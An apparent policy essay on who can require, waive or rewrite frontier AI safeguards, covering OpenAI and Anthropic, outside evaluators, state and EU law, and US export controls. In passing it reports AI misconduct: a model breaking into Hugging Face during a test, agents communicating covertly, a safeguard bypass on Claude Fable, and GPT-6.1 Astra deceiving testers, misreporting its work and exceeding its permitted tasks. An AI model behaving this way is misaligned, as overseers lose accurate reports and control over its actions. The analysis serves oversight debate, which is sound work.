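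Employees also had reason to be careful because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their allegation that the company punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the evidence from OpenAI's internal investigation. But the dismissals could make other staff more cautious even if OpenAI's account is true.

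### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 12 September, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in expanding outside evaluators' access and promised them "employee-like access". The November agreements give them narrower access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, in many cases, OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team.

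OpenAI defends the programme by saying that nobody has yet established standards for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurance, said that assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims under review. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls in that agreement, which was a less demanding promise than Altman's.

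The November terms may satisfy the Accord, but they don't provide employee-like access in the ordinary sense, since employees aren't usually limited to one training run or a list of approved colleagues. OpenAI will also find it harder to argue that wider access is impractical, because METR already has it at Anthropic, a direct competitor. Still, OpenAI called this a first phase, and the planned work with Transluce suggests that access may grow.

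Thezvi makes a more important criticism, that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. The assessments should produce better evidence about misalignment and monitoring, but they won't necessarily show whether the safeguards on a given model matched what the framework required for that model's rating. Anthropic, by contrast, has said that embedded evaluators should verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments.

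Even with employee-like access, outside evaluators may miss the main problem if they have too little time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site, Mother Jones reports, and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

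### Voluntary testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release, but it has no power to demand access to them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. Developers can legally refuse access, so an institute that wants to test future models early has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

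In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although American organisations had received access. If so, it was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic hadn't replied to ITPro by the time the site published *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A spokesperson for Britain's Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report to ITPro, saying only that the institute continued to work with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The legal news site Mondaq later described the decision as fact without naming a source. The report is probably right, since the government could easily have denied it, but it depends on the Financial Times.

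Anthropic's reason is unknown. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı* notes that the company had given only a few vetted organisations access to Mythos 5.1, all in the United States. The US government had also temporarily restricted exports of two earlier Anthropic models in June. Either fact might explain the decision. British officials reportedly worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies.

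British testing of Mythos 5.1 is still useful despite the model's limited release, because Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released more widely, uses the same underlying model with stricter protections for cybersecurity and biology. Tests of Mythos would show what someone might be able to do after getting past Fable's protections, which is close to the input the safeguard function requires. If the institute can test only when a company agrees, it may lose access to the model it could learn the most from.

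### What rivals can see of each other

A company that is willing to pay for strong safeguards if its competitors do the same has to know whether they are doing so. Imagine two companies that can each be careful or careless. If both are careful, each earns 3, and if both are careless, each earns 1. If only one is careful, it earns 0 and the careless one earns 2. A company that believes its rival will be careful with probability *q* expects to earn 3*q* by being careful and

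*2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q*

by being careless. Being careful pays only when *q* is above one half. Two companies that trust each other 40% of the way will both be careless, though each would rather have the careful outcome. If each could check the other's safeguards, that might be enough to change the result.

Visibility deters less cheating when cheating is more profitable. Suppose the careless company earns 4 against a careful rival. Each month, it earns 1 more than if both had stayed careful, until the rival notices and becomes careless too. After that, it earns 2 less each month than if both had stayed careful. Over 24 months, cheating is profitable only if it goes undetected for more than 16 months. Over 12 months, it must go undetected for more than 8. A yearly audit would therefore deter cheating over 24 months but come too late to deter it over 12.

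OpenAI complained about this lack of information when it described its pause in training as a costly choice, made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Developers can learn something by testing each other's models, as OpenAI reported that it and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Such tests show how a finished model behaves, but not whether a rival isolates its training runs, protects its weights or stops work when a monitor raises an alarm.

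An evaluator that works with several companies could see all of this, but competition also makes companies wary of comparison. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on a pilot involving several developers, that it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also called for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should see. According to a reader's comment on the report, a footnote acknowledged that companies could leave the process silently. Competitors then could not tell whether a missing company had never joined or had left after a bad result.

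Seeing a rival's safeguards can also lower standards, since OpenAI could cite a competitor's weak safeguards to invoke its marginal-risk clause. If companies agreed to match each other's safeguards, they would therefore need a minimum that doesn't fall when one of them breaks it. They could verify compliance without exchanging trade secrets if a shared evaluator told all of them, at the same time, which companies had met the minimum and which had refused to be checked.

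## Who inside a company can require, waive or rewrite safeguards

An outside evaluator who finds a weak safeguard can publish the finding, but only someone with authority over the company can order a stronger one. Inside the company, that authority consists of the powers to assess the risk, approve the safeguards, stop a training run or a release, and change the rule that ties safeguards to risk. A person who holds all four powers can decide how strict that rule is.

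### Advice and decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of the company's leaders from different departments. Staff send it one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

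The group's recommendations don't bind the company. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The group also reviews proposed changes to the framework, but it can only make recommendations on them, so the chief executive also controls what the framework says.

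The board is the main check on the chief executive. OpenAI (2024) set up the board's Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the other directors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its four original members, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. After a 90-day review, the committee called for independent governance of safety, which OpenAI agreed to adopt. By February 2025, OpenAI (2025) was describing the committee as overseeing major model releases.

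The committee can now require safeguards or halt a release, rather than only advise. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by a nonprofit, and the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, describes the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing it. Directors who decide on safety and security must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

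Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee has real power, although the public doesn't know which models it delayed or why.

The committee may still lack the staff and independence to use that power well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have their own staff to help oversee the company. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sits on the company's board, and so has a duty to both. OpenAI had agreed to add a second nonprofit-only director within a year of the restructuring, but hadn't done so by September 2026. It also hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", so outsiders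 don't know where the committee's authority ends.

A committee without staff learns about problems mainly from the people it oversees. Some OpenAI employees noticed agents communicating on an improvised message board in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain does not establish whether anyone told the committee about the message board or the earlier sandbox failures.

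### What happened to the preparedness team

The people who assess risk also have some power, because everyone above them relies on their work. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI gave this job to a Preparedness team, which would run evaluations, forecast risks and report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic model risks, at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW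 published the denial.

The Financial Times and OpenAI mostly agree on the new arrangement. The Financial Times described senior staff in existing teams taking over separate risks, and OpenAI described separate leaders for separate risks. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run preparedness since OpenAI hired him from Anthropic in February, moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself.

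There is a reasonable case for the change, since specialists who work beside the engineers may spot a problem sooner, and warnings sent to a central team can be ignored. But assessors in a product team may also come under pressure when they have to give their closest colleagues bad news about a launch. They have some protection from that pressure if Jain decides their pay and promotion. The split also makes it harder to see how risks combine, for example when a model's hacking skills weaken the safeguards against its other abilities. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to consider those combinations, but it depends on specialists to notice them.

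### Individual vetoes over training

卜 reports that under OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, the reviewers of a training run's safety case include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each of them can veto the run.

Suppose there are three reviewers, each of whom would object to a dangerous run 60% of the time and to a safe run 10% of the time. If they judge independently and a majority must object, a dangerous run goes ahead about 35% of the time. If one objection is enough, it goes ahead only

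*0.4³* ≈ 6%

of the time. The cost is that the company stops 27% of its safe runs instead of about 3%. Individual vetoes therefore make sense when a mistaken delay costs much less than a mistaken approval.

The benefit depends on the reviewers being independent. If all three relied on the same misleading test, or gave in to the same pressure from the chief executive, the dangerous run would go ahead about 40% of the time, as it would with one reviewer. OpenAI also tries to make approval a personal risk by holding the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and by counting this in performance reviews.

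A veto at a scheduled review is little help once a run is going wrong. In the 20 September incident, monitors flagged the model after 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A company also needs someone on duty who can stop a run without waiting for the senior reviewers.

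### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out its policy. Under version 2.2 of that policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether it had them. This gave the officer more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group has, because a release needed the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's. But the officer was also an employee, and interpreted the policy when its wording was unclear.

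The two of them had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic, before going ahead with a release that depended on such a decision. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, but the board only had to consult the Trust. The Trust's main power is to elect a majority of the board, which is too slow to affect a release planned for next week.

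The table compares the formal powers at the two companies.

| Body | Assess the risk | Approve safeguards | Stop a run or release | Change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold | Advises | Advises | Advises |
| OpenAI: chief executive or designate | Can decide without the group | Decides | Decides | Decides |
| OpenAI: senior reviewers of training | Review the safety case | Can refuse to accept them | Each can veto a reinforcement learning run | No special power |
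| OpenAI: board and its safety committee | Can demand reports | Can require more | Can halt a release | Committee sees material changes to the governance framework |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: officer and chief executive | Decide together | Decide together | Either can withhold approval | Propose changes |
| Anthropic, version 2.2: board | Receives the assessment | Can overrule management | Can overrule management | Approves changes |
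| Anthropic, version 2.2: Trust | Receives the assessment | No direct power | No direct power | Advises |

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Mint adds that it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

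Jain announced the decision and said, in a statement carried by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. The model had improved at persisting when a task became difficult, but Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within bounds.

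Press accounts of the announcement don't establish who decided to delay the model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated had the authority to make the final decision, unless the board intervened. The most likely explanation is therefore that leadership accepted advice from its safety staff, but Jain may have been the designated decision-maker, and the board's committee may have played a part.

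It is also unclear which rule applied. OpenAI said on 7 August that, under the Preparedness Framework, it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in the original Astra. In the statement about GPT-6.1, Jain referred to a "bar" but didn't mention a threshold or risk category.

The framework could have given OpenAI a reason to hold the model back. It requires protection against misalignment before OpenAI widely uses a model with High cyber capability inside the company. OpenAI can argue that the protection is adequate by showing that the model consistently follows instructions, and it lists lying to the user as evidence against that claim. If GPT-6.1 was as capable at hacking as the original Astra, its test results would have seriously weakened such an argument. But OpenAI may instead have made an ordinary judgement about product quality.

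The difference matters for the next release because, if the framework required OpenAI to hold the model back, OpenAI would have to break or change a published rule to release it unchanged, but if leadership only applied an unpublished standard, it could lower that standard without anyone outside noticing. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its caution but objects to a private company deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. This objection would apply even if OpenAI's internal process were excellent, because everyone in it except the nonprofit's directors works for the company that wants to sell the model.

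### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level, even if that meant pausing while other companies continued. Under version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause. The policy also separates the steps Anthropic will take by itself from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

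Anthropic argued that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then lead the field. Karnofsky adds an internal reason, that the prospect of a long pause put pressure on staff to reach convenient conclusions about risk.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors and none of them had promised to wait for it. The main changes since then were that the thresholds had come closer and the safeguards had proved extremely hard to build. A promise is supposed to hold in just those circumstances. Anyone who relied on Anthropic's promise, such as an employee who joined because of it or a legislator who thought it made a law unnecessary, had reason to feel misled.

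Williams and Freund answer that an honest retreat is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. That is a good reason to have changed the text, but it doesn't settle what should have replaced the pledge. If a pause depends on Anthropic having a lead, someone has to decide whether it is ahead, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to say the race is close. An outside body could make that judgement instead, using tests of several companies' models.

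Anthropic still discusses pauses under its new policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were followed. OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra that month, and Altman wrote that the company had always said it would act if it "felt" that capabilities were outpacing safety. Under both statements, each company's own leaders decide whether to pause.

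### Rules that their authors can rewrite

A company that considers only money will change its safeguard rule when complying costs more than changing it. For example, it would change the rule if complying cost USD 800 million and the change cost USD 200 million in lost trust. Compliance costs the most when a model needs protection that nobody has built yet.

A rule that nobody could change would also cause trouble, because a company couldn't replace a flawed test. OpenAI used to check safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model. In 2025 it abandoned that approach as flawed and began assessing each safeguard separately. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework covers and gave safety drills a lower priority. Both changes may have been sensible, but they show why outsiders can't treat a revision as simply an improvement or a weakening.

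A rule can also become outdated because its author doesn't revise it. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it designated Astra as Critical in September 2026 without having published an update. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising safeguards it should have specified beforehand. OpenAI had made some preparations, since it announced its new controls in August, but nobody could compare them with an earlier Critical standard.

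#### Notice periods

A company can promise that any weaker rule will take effect only after a delay. Suppose that a pause costs *c* a month and would last *L* months, that changing the rule costs *K* in lost trust, and that the old rule stays in force for *N* months after the company announces the change. Changing the rule saves money only if

*L > N + K/c*.

If *c* is USD 100 million, *K* is USD 200 million and there is no notice period, the company gains by changing the rule whenever the pause would last more than two months. With six months' notice, it gains only if the pause would last more than eight months. An outdated threshold would stay in force for at most six months after the company decided to replace it, which seems tolerable. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

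A notice period would not have preserved Anthropic's pledge. Karnofsky thought the necessary protection might have required a pause of years, so the company would still have gained by changing the policy and waiting out the notice period. But the notice period would have given outsiders time to object and competitors and governments time to respond. A company could evade a notice period by combining stricter and weaker requirements in one revision, so the delay should apply separately to each weakened requirement.

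#### Published reasons

OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework, with the reasons for them, within 30 days after making them. Critics can then test the reasons, but by then OpenAI may already have released a model under the new rule. Publishing the same document 30 days before the change would be a small burden on OpenAI and would give readers a chance to find mistakes.

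A company's reasons for changing safeguards are also more useful if it has said in advance what would justify a change. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, which allows weaker safeguards after a rival's careless release, states its conditions beforehand. Readers can then ask whether those conditions were met, instead of judging an explanation written after the company knew what it wanted to do.

Companies can weaken a rule without editing it, so a record of edits isn't enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 document "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely sets a level of assurance. Where it sets none, leadership can ask for less assurance without changing the text.

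OpenAI can also rely on a second document, the governance framework it wrote for regulators and published in May 2026. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the newer document omits the halt at Critical capability and mostly covers models released outside the company. It also says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside expertise. OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework.

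#### Approval by a separate body

A second body can stop a self-serving change if its approval is required and it doesn't share the interest behind the change. OpenAI presents material changes to the governance framework to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring its approval. The committee could perhaps use its authority over safety decisions to block a change, but OpenAI hasn't published the terms of that authority.

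Anthropic's policy required the board's approval, but Anthropic still withdrew the pledge. The directors may have been right to agree, but they were responsible for the company that would have borne the cost of a pause. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that someone without that interest would have agreed. Requiring the Trust's consent for any weaker commitment would have been a stronger test, since its members have no financial stake, though they would also need technical advice from people who don't work for management.

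#### Whistleblower channels

Any OpenAI employee can report a suspected breach of the Preparedness Framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive information. Under the September guidelines, staff can request the original records of a misaligned model's behaviour while the company investigates a serious incident. This access matters because an employee who can't see the assessment is unlikely to notice if leadership ignores it.

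Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint concerned the officer. That exception is necessary because the officer approves decisions that staff might complain about. At OpenAI, the dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage reports regardless of the company's written policy, in which case legal protection for employees becomes important.

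Even a channel that employees trust is designed for reporting breaches, and a company that changes a rule before acting hasn't broken it. An employee who thinks a proposed change is unsafe needs to reach the people voting on it before they decide. Companies could make this possible by circulating proposed changes to staff and sending staff objections, unedited, to the board.

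## What governments and courts can compel

A government can punish a developer for refusing to comply, which neither a company's board nor an outside evaluator can do. The mildest laws only require disclosure, while others make a developer follow its own rule, admit an outside auditor, install a particular safeguard, or stop. British law on offshore oil and gas does all of this and shows how much force a safety case can have.

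### The British offshore regime

On 6 July 1988, gas escaped and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Workers had taken a safety valve off a pump for maintenance, and the next shift, unaware of this, started the pump. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping into shared pipelines, which fed the fire, while their managers hesitated to stop production without permission from shore. The disaster killed 167 people.

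Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator be required to write a safety case and get a regulator to accept it. The government put this into law with the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. Under the current version, an operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. The operator must then follow the case, submit material changes for acceptance, and review the whole case at least every five years. Independent specialists verify the equipment that matters most for safety, and inspectors can order improvements or stop dangerous work.

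The regulator judges whether the operator has found the major hazards and controlled them, but it doesn't design the safeguards. The operator stays responsible if something goes wrong. An operator can't start production with an unconvincing case, so it has a strong reason to produce a better one.

Cullen also wanted a different regulator. The Department of Energy had overseen safety while promoting oil production. Safety oversight moved to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no stake in output.

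Operators of existing offshore platforms had submitted their safety cases by November 1993, and the regulator had accepted all of them by November 1995. A frontier AI model can be obsolete in two years, so under a similar regime for AI, regulators would have to either review cases much faster or accept a developer's process for a whole series of models and re-examine it only when something important changed.

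The table compares the offshore regime with the main AI laws.

| Regime | Disclosure | Following one's own rule | Outside audit | A particular safeguard | A halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore regime | Safety case, to the regulator | Required | Independent checks of critical equipment | Inspectors can order improvements | No operation before acceptance |
| California, SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incidents, internal-use summaries | Required | None required | No power | No power |
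| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Required | None required | No power | No power |
| EU AI Act | Documents and incidents, to the authorities | Indirect, through a code of practice | The Commission can test a model or appoint experts | The Commission can require risk reduction | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |

### State laws on disclosure and adherence

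California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it imposes more duties on those with annual revenue above USD 500 million. Each of these larger developers must explain in its framework how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessment and any role outsiders played.

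The state gets some information that the public doesn't. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If it redacts a published document, it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

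SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, but lets it weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty, so a group like the Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of violating its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex, cannot sue. The maximum fine is USD 1 million per violation, which by itself would rarely outweigh the cost of delaying a release.

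California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone much further. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and to hire outside auditors every year. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version also barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. The amended Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to USD 1 million for a first violation and USD 3 million for later ones.

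In both states, governors removed or rejected the power to stop a release and kept the duty to disclose. That duty still has some force, because a company that lies to the state about its safeguards risks a penalty, and an employee who reports the lie has legal protection. But a developer that honestly publishes a weak framework and follows it complies with the law.

### Outside audits

Legislators can promote audits without requiring them. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct, but it wouldn't oblige developers to hire them. The original version of SB 813, from the same year, would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models if state-approved private bodies had certified those models.

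Liability gives a company a reason to assess risk honestly, and SB 813 would have weakened that reason for any developer that could satisfy a certifier. If certifiers competed for customers, developers could choose the most lenient one.

The effect of requiring companies to admit auditors, whether under Illinois's SB 315 or a federal bill, depends largely on what happens after a bad report. A company can ignore an auditor who reports only to it. The requirement is closer to the offshore model if the report goes to an authority with power to act.

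### What the European Commission can order

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify which safeguards a given level of risk requires.

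A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides some of the missing detail. Companies may sign it or show that they comply in some other way. A company that signs the chapter on safety and security agrees to define in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, and to proceed with a model only if the risk is acceptable. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. The company chooses the level of risk itself but must defend that choice to the AI Office, which can disagree.

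Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Access for an evaluation may extend to the source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

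So the Commission's powers extend as far as the offshore regulator's, but it generally uses them after release. Suppose a regulator can examine ten models a year and developers finish 30. Under the offshore rule, 20 models would have to wait, while under the EU Act those 20 would go on sale unexamined and the Commission would have to find the dangerous ones. The European approach suits products whose faults do limited damage before a recall. It is much less suited to a model that could help with a biological weapon, and it can't undo the publication of a model's weights.

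### Models that never reach the market

Critics of the EU Act claim that models used only inside a company largely escape it, and the text mostly supports them. The duties on general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. The preamble adds that the duties shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights.

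That passage also limits the exception. A developer that ran a customer service on a private model could hardly deny that the model is essential to the service. It is less clear whether a model that writes most of a product's code, or produces training data for its successor, is essential in the same sense. If a company later puts the model on sale in Europe, it must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including its training.

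A model that a company trains in California, uses only for its own research there and never sells would probably stay outside the Act. This gap matters because a model can do damage before release, as the unreleased OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face during a test. Under SB 53, California receives summaries of the risk from internal use, and a large developer's framework must cover that risk. The state can't order a safeguard in response, so its powers are weaker than Europe's, though it gets more information about the models that Europe's powers don't reach.

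### The White House accord

The federal government has relied mainly on promises. In September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

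Anthropic's Dario Amodei welcomed it but argued that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He is right about any danger that one careless developer could cause alone. If six companies decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its promise through a difficult year, the chance that all six do is about 53%.

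### Who suspended Claude Fable 5

The United States had already forced a company to withdraw a model under export control law, which wasn't written for AI safety. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a directive on two new Anthropic models: Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Mythos 5, a restricted version with fewer safeguards. The directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

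Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the government had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect at once and that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality.

The reason is less certain because the government's letter gave no details. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites earlier reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department. Amazon is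 a major investor in Anthropic, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack by a rival.

Anthropic argued in its defence that Fable's marginal risk was small, because withdrawing it protects almost nobody if other models offer the same help. A government that measured risk against a fixed baseline might reply that the other models should have stronger protection too. Anthropic anticipated this reply and said that applying the standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. Outsiders can't settle the argument without the government's evidence, and the fullest account of that evidence comes from Anthropic, the company the government suspended.

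The restriction was a poor match for the danger Anthropic described. A method of bypassing safeguards works equally well for American and foreign criminals, and the order covered foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix the problem. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the flawed safeguards would have stayed in use for every American customer.

The department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions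 if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The government thus obtained new safeguards from one developer without a statute that listed them, a published standard or a hearing.

OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that same month at the government's request. An executive order signed in June had created a voluntary scheme under which developers could offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI might not have felt free to refuse the request, since Anthropic had just lost access to its own product.

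Two days before the suspension, Amodei had called for the government to have legal authority to block or reverse the release of models that fail mandatory safety tests. Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that Amodei compared AI models to aircraft. Anthropic repeated the principle in its 12 June statement, but said the government should exercise such a power through a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. That position is consistent, because an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft but has published airworthiness standards that the manufacturer can try to meet.

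### Bills and proposals in the United States

Anthropic then drafted a bill setting out the process it wanted, and in October 2026 it confirmed that it had been showing the draft to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework behind the bill covers developers of very large models if they earn more than USD 500 million a year from AI or spend more than USD 1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents.

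Evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek a halt, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than USD 1 billion of damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) also lists automated research that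 makes these risks worse. The halt could cover development and internal use as well as release, but the department would have to explain why a milder measure wasn't enough.

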